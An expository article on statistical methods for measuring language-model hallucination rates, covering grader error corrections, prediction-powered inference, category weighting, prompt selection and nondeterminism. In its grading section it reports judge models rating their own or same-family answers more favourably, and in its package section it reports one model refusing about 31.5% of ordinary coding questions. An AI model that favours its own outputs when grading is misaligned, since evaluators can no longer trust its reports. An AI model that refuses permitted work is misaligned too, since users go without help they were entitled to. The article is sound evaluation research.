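The F1 for this table is 0.86. However, precision and F1 depend on how common hallucinations are, and two thirds of these summaries contained one. If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded answers of which 5% were hallucinated, only 24% of its flags would be right and its F1 would be 0.37. A high F1 on a test set with many hallucinations therefore doesn't mean that the grader will do well on a model that seldom hallucinates.

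The reference used for grading matters as much as the score. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus used his own life as the reference. He gave each model a single prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and marked the false statements himself. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the results list 33. Thirteen made no mistakes. The benchmark counts false facts without adjusting for length. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest and had at least ten false facts, while the shortest had none. The counting isn't exact even with a grader who knows the truth, since GPT-4 has eight false facts in one part of the paper and seven in another.

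Monperrus then tested whether models could do the grading. Five of them received each biography with a list of all the false facts he had found across the models, and had to identify which ones appeared in it. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.93 (precision 0.99, recall 0.88), and GPT-4o mini did worst, with 0.29. Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the errors than Gemini (recall 0.92), but 28% of its flags were wrong.

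The 0.93 measures how well Gemini matched text to a list of known errors, which is easier than finding errors without a list. As Monperrus notes, a grader working this way can't detect an error that isn't on the list. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote a biography of him, it got four facts wrong, including the year of his doctorate and the university where he did his postdoctoral work. Without the list, it might well have accepted the same mistakes in another model's answer.

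A grader can also look more accurate than it is if it is tested on the same answers that were used to adjust its instructions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* tuned its grading instructions on 540 hand-labeled answers, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then tried them on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels fell from 0.56 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kimi's agreement stayed at 0.71.

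### From grading errors to a wrong rate

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are hallucinated, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are hallucinated, and the grader flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 sound answers, or 47.5 on average. The total is 92.5 flags, so the observed rate is 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half the flags are false alarms.

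With *r* for the true rate, *q* for the observed rate, *S<sub>e</sub>* for sensitivity and *S<sub>p</sub>* for specificity, the general formula is

$$q = r\,S_e + (1-r)(1-S_p)$$

The same grader can also make a rate look too low. At a true rate of one third, the missed hallucinations and the false alarms cancel out. Above that rate, misses outnumber false alarms, so a true rate of 60% is measured as 56%.

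If we know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the formula for *r*:

$$r=\frac{q+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}=\frac{0.0925+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.0425}{0.85}=0.05$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. Its formula estimates the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for hallucinations.

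The correction makes the result less precise for two reasons. First, dividing by 0.85 increases any random error in the observed rate by about 18%. This divisor, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. For a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each, it is only 0.2, and the correction multiplies random error by five.

Second, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. They have to come from a sample of answers that people have graded too. If the sample happens to put specificity at 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate in the example is 2.7%. If it puts it at 97%, the corrected rate is 7.2%. Lee and colleagues include both sources of error in an approximate variance (the square of the typical error):

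$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{1}{(S_e+S_p-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M}+\frac{(1-r)^2S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0}+\frac{r^2S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *M* is the number of answers graded only by the machine, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of sound and hallucinated answers in the human-graded sample. More machine grading shrinks only the first term. When hallucinations are rare, the second term is usually the largest, so most human grading should go to sound answers, to estimate how often the machine wrongly flags them.

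The uncorrected rate looks more precise than the corrected one, but grading errors bias it. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that passed 30% of the incorrect answers and rejected 10% of the correct ones. They built 95% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

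*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with human labels, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The team calculated an interval by recomputing the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the sensitivity and specificity within the uncertainty expected from 164 labeled pairs.

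### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the machine grades the same sample and a much larger set. The difference between the human and machine grades on the sample shows how far off the machine is.

Suppose the machine flags 9.25% of 2,000 answers as hallucinations. People grade another 200 answers and find 10 hallucinations (5%), while the machine flags 19 of the same 200 (9.5%). The machine overcounted by 4.5 percentage points in this sample, so we subtract 4.5 from 9.25 and estimate a hallucination rate of 4.75%. We can reach the same estimate from the human result. The machine flagged a slightly larger share of the small sample than of the large set (9.5% against 9.25%), so the small sample probably had slightly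 more hallucinations too, and we lower the human figure of 5% by the 0.25-point difference.

How far to adjust should depend on how good the machine is. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

$$\hat r=\text{human rate in sample}+\lambda\,(\text{machine rate in large set}-\text{machine rate in sample})$$

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the machine's grades. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.44 in this example. They also prove that in large samples the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

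The next table compares the methods using the formulas of Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. It assumes that the same machine grader marks 2,000 answers, each to a different prompt, and that people grade a random 200 of them. The entries are the expected estimate and the approximate half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
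| Machine labels, uncorrected | 9.25 ± 1.3 | 30.5 ± 2.0 |
| Human labels only | 5 ± 3.0 | 30 ± 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5 ± 3.9 | 30 ± 4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5 ± 3.4 | 30 ± 4.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 5 ± 2.4 | 30 ± 3.8 |

At a true rate of 5%, both Rogan–Gladen and the basic form of prediction-powered inference do worse than using only the 200 human labels and ignoring the 2,000 machine labels. At 30%, all three combined methods do better than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found real cases of both outcomes for Rogan–Gladen. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven model graders they tried was accurate enough for the method to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

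If hallucinations are more common in the human-graded sample than in the test, prediction-powered inference can be biased, but Rogan–Gladen still works as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the test. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation also assumes that earlier labels don't influence which answers people grade next. Software for this kind of calculation includes the evalstats package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

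### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Repeating each prompt reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. If a model answers "Matthew Ridgway" to the ambiguous MacArthur question in all five generations, the grader counts five hallucinations because the reference answer lists only Truman. In a set of 40 prompts, one faulty reference answer can add up to 2.5 percentage points to a model's hallucination rate, no matter how many times each prompt is repeated.

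The same is true of the whole score. If the true rate is 5%, more generations bring the average from the example's grader closer to its long-run value of 9.25%, and the interval narrows around that wrong value. Running the grader several times on each answer helps only where its label varies from run to run. Finding the rest of the error requires comparing its labels with better ones, as Jackson and colleagues did when they chose the AA-Omniscience grader for its agreement with manual grading.

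### When the grader favors one model

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, it shrinks the gap between their hallucination rates but keeps them in the right order. With the grader above, true rates of 30% and 20% become 30.5% and 22%. A grader whose specificity differs between models can make equally accurate models look different. If both models hallucinate in 10% of their answers, but the grader's specificity is 95% for the first model's plain style and 90% for the second model's more elaborate one, the observed rates are 13.5% and 18%, so the second model appears to hallucinate a third more often.

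There is good evidence that graders treat models differently. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer code would pass particular tests, and could check the answers by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. Most of the other graders showed a much smaller bias, and a few showed none. A likely explanation is that whatever led GPT-5 to write the faulty code also kept it from detecting the fault. If so, the same bias would appear when models grade their own factual errors. On a second benchmark, a majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

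Other studies measure which answers a grader prefers, rather than which it calls false. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers without being shown which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the models were probably responding more to style or reasoning than to the name. Awuni and colleagues found that the preference extends to models in the same family. Across four families of open models, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in their own family than from graders in the others.

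The length of an answer can also affect its grade. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, although some of the longer answers may have been better, and the doctors' review that could settle this was incomplete. Soumik separated length from quality by padding answers without adding content. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter ones. Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of the graders, and four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. These biases probably matter less when the grader only has to compare a name or a date with a reference.

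A grader that judges one model's answers less reliably than another's can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader it appeared 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The grader's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake despite belonging to the same family as Gemma 3, so the cause wasn't favoritism toward a grader's own family.

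The Rogan–Gladen correction increased the error when Fiedler used one sensitivity and specificity for both models, turning the 12.7 points into 33. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, three times the true size. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the models. The study of Models A and B has only 400 answers, so if they are short, people could grade them all without knowing which model wrote each one.

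## How are prompt categories chosen, and what does an average over them mean?

Even if every label is correct, a hallucination rate describes only the prompts the tester chose. The team in the invented study wrote eight prompts in each of five categories. Another team could have picked different categories, or put 20 prompts in one category and five in each of the others, and found that A hallucinates less than B.

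Testers usually base prompt categories on common human mistakes, the supposed causes of a model's errors, a list of traps, or questions people really ask.

### Misconceptions and supposed causes

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, has 817 questions based on human misconceptions, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. Some people would answer each question wrongly because they hold a false belief, for example that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model trained on human writing may well repeat that belief.

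The dataset is now mainly of historical interest, but newer benchmarks still borrow from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 471 of its questions in *PRISM*, and the 24 models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, answered between 48% and 76% of them correctly. Lin, Hilton and Evans picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Most questions aren't like that, so the top score doesn't mean that the best model gives a false answer to a quarter of what people ask it.

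PRISM has 9,448 prompts in 65 subtasks. Wu and colleagues sort them into four categories by the presumed cause of a wrong answer. The last three columns give the hallucination rates of three models.

| Category | Presumed cause | Example of a subtask | Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | The model has learned something false or outdated, or mixes two things up | Telling apart people with the same name | 1,933 | 13.8% | 16.3% | 25.5% |
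| Knowledge missing | The model never learned the fact | Recent news, private information, fictional animals | 2,078 | 6.4% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Reasoning error | The model has the facts but combines them wrongly | Mathematics, summarizing | 2,995 | 19.7% | 17.2% | 54.5% |
| Instruction-following error | The reply breaks an explicit rule | Keeping to a word limit, replying in German | 2,442 | 15.8% | 10.9% | 23.4% |

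This use of "hallucination" is very broad. A 200-word reply to a request for 150 words counts against the model even if everything in it is true. For open-ended tasks, a grading model gives each answer a mark from 0 to 5, and an answer marked 3 counts as 40% hallucinated.

The causes are also only presumed. A language model assigned each prompt to a category after reading the question and the reference answer, and expert reviewers then checked whether the main difficulty matched the category. Neither step shows why a particular model failed. If a small model confuses two politicians with the same name, it may have mixed up what it learned about them, or it may never have learned about one of them.

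Separate categories are still useful because a change to a model can improve results in one and worsen them in another. When Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model further on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, its hallucination rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%. But its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%, and its rate of instruction-following errors rose from 35% to 62%. A tester who measured only mathematics would have seen the improvement and missed both increases.

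### Requests that nobody can fulfill

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) bases its prompt categories on a taxonomy of traps for models that write code. Each of its 270 trap prompts asks for something impossible or nonexistent, or contains some other catch, such as a misspelled name. One asks how to use the package dotenv-vault-lite from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages (ready-made code that programmers install). No such package exists. DeepSeek V3.2 replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models in the study failed on the same prompt. This kind of error is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for programmers to install the attacker's code.

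The 17 models, all with openly available weights, answered each prompt once. They hallucinated in 54% of their answers and refused in 31%. In the other 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The rate varied widely between subcategories:

| What the prompt asks for | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
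| Nonexistent Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| Nonexistent C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Nonexistent Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Nonexistent Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Nonexistent Java API | 33% | 15% |

Misspelled names of real packages, with 14%, and classic programming problems with a twist, with 5%, were at the bottom of the full list. Models usually accepted a name unless it looked wrong.

The npm figure comes from only 12 prompts. Dasu and colleagues use 6 to 20 prompts per subcategory and draw conclusions only about three larger families. They made up all the false names by hand, so the Java names may have been less convincing than the JavaScript ones. To show that models are less prone to hallucinate about Java, a study would need many more names, invented in the same way for each language.

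The family results are more reliable. For theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that breaks a proven limit, the rate fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. For plausible things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The apparent benefit of larger models therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

The wording around the task mattered too. Dasu and colleagues wrapped each task in one of ten standard phrasings. Models hallucinated in 64% of answers when the prompt asked for an example for internal documentation, 44% when it began "Quick question", and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is about 21 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Because each task had only one phrasing, the comparison is between different tasks, and the documentation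 prompts may just have contained harder traps. This is less likely because the phrasings ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the subcategories.

They also calculated that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model 15%. Knowing the prompt is therefore more useful than knowing the model for guessing whether an answer in this dataset is a hallucination, even though the models' hallucination rates ranged from 23% to 90%. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the rest of the variation could come from chance or from particular models failing on particular prompts. The 34% is specific to this set of prompts. A benchmark with only npm packages would have a lower figure because nearly all its prompts would be equally hard.

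A model could do well on traps by refusing everything, so Dasu and colleagues added 91 solvable requests that each differ slightly from a trap. Of the 1,547 answers to these, only one was a mistaken refusal and about 5% were hallucinations. Models that hallucinated more on the traps also tended to hallucinate more on the solvable requests, with a correlation of 0.64, which is some evidence that the traps measure a general tendency to make things up. The traps are still far from a perfect guide, since DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on 53% of them and on none of the solvable requests.

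### Ordinary requests

Models also invent packages when the prompt contains no false name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked whether the packages in their answers existed. The study first appeared in May 2026, but the figures here are from the November version, which checked the names against the live registries and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

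About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest. Each source supplied two sets of questions, so the last two columns have two figures each.

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of generations | Stack Overflow, per mention | Model-written, per mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.03%, 3.46% | 3.79%, 4.19% |
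| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 2.00%, 2.56% | 4.56%, 5.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 2.67%, 3.04% | 5.37%, 6.15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.68%, 4.15% | 4.97%, 5.70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 1.52%, 1.82% | 5.37%, 6.28% |

The first column of figures is the share of package mentions that refer to nonexistent packages, and the second is the share of generations with at least one such mention. GPT-5.4-mini is the worst by the first measure and the best by the second, mainly because it refused, or returned no usable code, on 31.5% of the questions. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the rate per generation but not the rate per mention. If we leave out refusals, GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated in about 3.1% of its generations, and Haiku has the lowest rate, at 2.4%.

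All five models did worse on the model-written questions. Across all models, 4.79% and 5.44% of the package mentions in the two model-written sets were hallucinations, compared with 2.28% and 3.10% for Stack Overflow. Churilov suggests that model-written questions are less like the text the models trained on, and concludes that rates from Stack Overflow are a lower bound for real use. The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the questions programmers type into a chatbot may be closer to Stack Overflow than to model-written questions.

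The source of the questions also changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five models on both Stack Overflow sets. It had the highest rate on one model-written set and tied for the highest on the other.

The contrast with the traps is even larger. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 made-up npm and Rust packages in the study by Dasu and colleagues, but only 2.9% of its JavaScript package mentions in Churilov's study were hallucinations. (DeepSeek may have switched to a newer model under the same name around the time of Churilov's test.) More models failed the JavaScript traps than the Python traps, but on ordinary questions all five of Churilov's models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones. How often models hallucinate packages therefore depends on whether the user has already supplied a false name.

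Sampling real conversations is the most direct way to learn about ordinary use. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions*, built their benchmark AuthenHallu this way. They started with a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023, used a clustering program to group the users' questions by topic, and drew 400 conversations from the groups in proportion to their size. People then labeled the 800 answers in those conversations.

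Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of the answers. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates and times, 36% for medicine and health, 32% for geography and world affairs, 17% for business writing, and zero for six topics, including jokes and greetings. The models are long out of date, but the rates show how much an average over real use can depend on what people ask. A larger share of greetings, for example, would have lowered the overall rate.

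A sample of real conversations can still be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed those with redacted names or very long questions. They also dropped the groups about computer code and story writing, which are hard to grade objectively. That last step left about 25,600 of 48,000 conversations, so the 31.4% rate leaves out much of what people used chatbots for. The rate also includes 85 answers that didn't address the user's request, such as a general description of amphetamines in reply to a question about how to make them. Without these, it would be about 21%.

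When real questions are private or hard to obtain, testers can imitate them. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used the government website gov.uk to create 22,066 questions about British public services, with answers. A language model wrote the questions as if from people of different ages, regions and levels of education, in the style of posts on public forums, mainly Reddit. The questions cover all 16 topics on the gov.uk home page, including benefits and childcare.

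The procedure produced nine questions for every web page, so topics with more pages have more questions. Majithia and colleagues say that the uneven numbers reflect the structure of gov.uk and are not sampling bias. That is true if the aim is to test knowledge of the website, but the uneven numbers would bias an estimate of how often the public gets a wrong answer, because the number of pages on a topic needn't match the number of people who ask about it. They cite a 2011 study from Ontario in which most of the questions were about things like recreation and leisure and had little to do with government.

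The Open Data Institute, the London research body behind the benchmark, reports that the 11 models it tested were generally accurate but rarely said they didn't know something. All of them also had what it calls a "long tail" of badly wrong answers. An average over 22,066 questions doesn't show that tail, and the accuracy of the other answers doesn't help someone who gets a badly wrong one about a tax bill.

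### Weights can decide the winner

Every average over categories gives each of them a weight, whether or not the tester meant to choose one. Suppose that two of the five categories in the invented study are plain recall ("What is the capital of Mongolia?") and false premises ("Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?", when in fact he accepted it). The two models have these rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
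|---|---|---|
| Recall prompts | 10% | 20% |
| False-premise prompts | 50% | 30% |
| Average with equal weights | 30% | 25% |
| Average with 90% recall and 10% false premises | 14% | 21% |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if nine prompts in ten are plain recall. The labels are the same in both cases. If *r<sub>c</sub>* is a model's rate in category *c* and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight of that category, with the weights adding up to 1, the average is

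$$R=\sum_{c} w_c\, r_c$$

With weight *w* on recall, the two models tie when

$$10w+50(1-w)=20w+30(1-w)$$

which gives *w* = 2/3. A is the better choice for users who ask plain recall questions more than two thirds of the time, and B for everyone else. The order can change like this only when each model does better in at least one category. If B had the lower rate in both, it would win under any weights.

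An *equal-prompt average*, or micro-average, gives every prompt the same weight, so a category's weight is its share of the prompts. An *equal-category average*, or macro-average, gives every category the same weight, however many prompts it has. The two averages are equal in the invented study because each of the five categories has eight prompts. AA-Omniscience uses an equal-prompt average, so each of its 42 topics counts in proportion to its number of questions.

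PRISM gives its four categories equal weight in the average, and this decides which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 13.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 14.3% (lower is better). If the categories are weighted by number of prompts, Gemini leads with 14.4% to Claude's 14.5%, because it does better on reasoning and instructions, which have more prompts. Claude does better on the two knowledge categories. These results suggest that the models are about equally good on this benchmark.

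The weights inside a category can matter even more. PRISM also averages subtasks equally, and eight of the 15 subtasks for knowledge errors have fewer than 50 questions each. Together these eight contain about 16% of the questions but get more than half the weight. Claude Opus 4.5 answered at least 95% correctly in each of them. If every question counted the same, its rate of knowledge errors would be about 25% instead of 13.8%. For the code traps, the published figure is the higher one. Dasu and colleagues count every prompt equally and get 54%, while an equal average of their three families would be about 47%, because the smallest family is also the easiest.

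Both kinds of average depend on the tester's choices. An equal-prompt average depends on how many prompts the tester happened to write or find for each category, and an equal-category average depends on how the tester divides the prompts into categories. For example, if the tester splits false premises into one category about people and another about events, and each model's rate is the same in both, false premises go from half the weight to two thirds. B's lead then grows from 5 points to 10, although no prompt or answer has changed.

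A third option is to weight each category by how often it occurs in real use. A company whose records show that 80% of its customers' questions are plain recall can give that category a weight of 80%, provided the tester has published a rate for each category. These rates come from fewer prompts than the overall average, so they are less certain. Frequency may also be the wrong basis when some errors do more harm than others. Questions about drug interactions may be rare in a hospital's records but still matter more than all the questions about visiting hours.

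The weights can even differ between two models on the same prompts if the average leaves out abstentions. Suppose Models C and D each get 100 recall prompts and 100 with a false premise:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: wrong / attempted | 10 / 100 (10%) | 12 / 100 (12%) |
| False premise: wrong / attempted | 40 / 100 (40%) | 10 / 20 (50%) |
| Both: wrong / attempted | 50 / 200 (25%) | 22 / 120 (18%) |

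D has the higher rate in each category but the lower rate overall, a reversal that statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. It abstained on 80 of the harder prompts, so recall prompts make up most of the answers in its average but only half of those in C's. If we divide by all 200 prompts instead, the categories have the same weights for both models, and the overall rates are 25% for C and 11% for D. D's rate is still lower, and the category rates now show that this is because it gave far fewer false answers to the false-premise prompts.

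### Choosing prompts that a model got wrong

Many testers try candidate prompts on a model and keep the ones it fails on. This makes the benchmark harder but also changes what the score means.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts and uses Model F to filter them. F hallucinates 10% of the time on 800 of the prompts and 60% of the time on the other 200, so its rate over the whole pool is 20%. The tester runs each prompt once and keeps the ones where F hallucinated. The table gives the expected numbers.

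| Candidate prompts | Number | F's rate | Kept after one run | Hallucinations when F answers the kept prompts again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 800 | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Harder | 200 | 60% | 120 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 80 |

On the 200 kept prompts, F's hallucination rate was 100% in the first run, since that was the condition for keeping them. In the second run it was about 40%, although the model was the same. F had hallucinated on some of these prompts because they are hard and on others by chance, and the chance failures mostly didn't repeat, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The new rate was still twice F's rate on the original pool, because hard prompts were more likely to be kept.

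The general result is short. Let *p* be F's probability of hallucinating on a particular prompt, with average μ and variance τ² over the pool. A prompt gets into the benchmark with probability *p*, so the expected rate in the second run is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\frac{\mu^2+\tau^2}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\mu}$$

In the example, μ is 0.2 and τ² is 0.04, which gives a rate of 40%. If all prompts were equally hard, τ² would be zero and the rate would fall to 20%. If F always failed on some prompts and never on the others, the rate would stay at 100%.

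Regression to the mean can make a useless remedy look effective. A developer might collect 200 prompts on which a model hallucinated, add "Be careful and check your facts" to the instructions, run the prompts again and see the hallucination rate drop from 100% to 40%. In this example, the drop would have happened without the new instruction. To find out whether the instruction helped, the developer also has to rerun the prompts without it. Keeping only prompts on which F fails three times in a row reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. About 44 prompts would remain, and F would hallucinate on about 59% of them in a fourth run.

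The filter also puts F at a disadvantage against other models. Suppose Model G also hallucinates on 20% of the 1,000 candidates, but the prompts that are hard for G are unrelated to those that are hard for F. G will then hallucinate on about 20% of the kept prompts and F on 40%, so G looks twice as good. If the tester reports F's original answers instead of new ones, G looks five times as good. The disadvantage disappears if the same prompts are hard for both models, and real pairs of models probably lie in between. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 of the 270 code-trap prompts, so models overlap a good deal on at least some kinds of error.

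Selecting hard prompts is still useful, because a prompt that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. PRISM has 44 questions about fictional phones and fictional military matters, and all 24 models got every one of them right, even though Wu and colleagues used a program that was supposed to discard trivial questions. If the team in the invented study added 60 prompts like these to its 40, the rates of 30% and 20% would become 12% and 8%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 4, and the team would have collected 600 more answers without learning anything about the order of A and B. Prompts that every model fails, such as 11 of the code traps, are just as uninformative.

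Hard prompts also make rare errors easier to study. If a model hallucinates in 1% of its ordinary answers, finding 30 hallucinations takes about 3,000 answers, but only about 60 with prompts on which it fails half the time. For a developer who wants to understand and fix hallucinations, finding examples quickly matters more than knowing the rate in ordinary use.

Some of the drawbacks are avoidable. A tester can filter with models that won't be part of the comparison, or choose prompts by a property of the question instead of by failure, as Bang and colleagues did with the difficulty levels of PreciseWikiQA. The tester can also keep a known share of the prompts that the model got right. In the example, the tester could keep all 200 prompts on which F hallucinated and a random 100 of the other 800, and count each of those 100 eight times. On a new run, F would hallucinate on about 40% of the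 first group and 15% of the second, so the weighted average would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%, which is F's rate over the original pool.

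## What changes when the same question is asked again or reworded?

Model F, in the last example, hallucinated on 200 prompts in one run and on only about 80 of the same prompts in the next. This variation comes mostly from sampling, which a tester can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. That should make the answers identical every time, but the same prompt often still gets different answers.

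### Why answers vary at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the fullest explanation and traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

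A server usually processes requests from several users together, in a *batch*. Batches are larger when the server is busy, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The differences in the results are tiny, but as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, they can change which word ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. The rest of the reply then continues from a different word, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

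Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel processing doesn't cause the variation in ordinary text generation, because the same batch always gives the same result. Many engineers blame it, on the theory that a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a random seed, a common remedy, makes the sampling repeatable, but that only changes to the serving software can remove the batch effect.

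The lab tested such a change on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from China. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a commentary on the article, 1,000 requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies with the usual software. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical. The 80 replies needn't contain 80 different facts, since changing one word makes a reply different. Making replies repeatable also slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of the serving program SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the lab's own version.

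Other features of the serving software can change an answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that save time by reusing stored calculations from text already processed. Even when requests are sent one at a time, an answer can depend on whether the server reuses these calculations or redoes them. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the serving software changed. That largest shift isn't typical, but it is bigger than the gap between Models A and B.

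One answer per prompt is not enough, even if the server is perfectly repeatable. If the most likely answer to a question about a birthday is wrong, the server will give the same wrong date 1,000 times, and the tester will not learn how often a user with normal sampling would get that date. To estimate how often, the tester has to ask several times with the same settings as the product.

### Grading only the most common answer

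In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how often chatbots hallucinate about the law in different cities. They rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit so that each could have come from anywhere. They then asked three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each request for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarize a relevant law. The answers varied even at temperature zero, so they ran every query ten times and kept only the most common answer. Two lawyers checked the 900 remaining summaries against the laws and found hallucinations in 45% of those for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include minor errors, such as a reference to the wrong subsection.

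Grading the most common answer makes the result depend less on luck, but it measures something different from the average. Suppose a prompt has one possible right answer and one possible wrong one. If a model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer will be the majority in 16% of sets of five answers, and if the model gives it 70% of the time, in 84% of them. A majority vote therefore makes a model look better than an average does on prompts it usually gets right, and worse on prompts it usually gets wrong.

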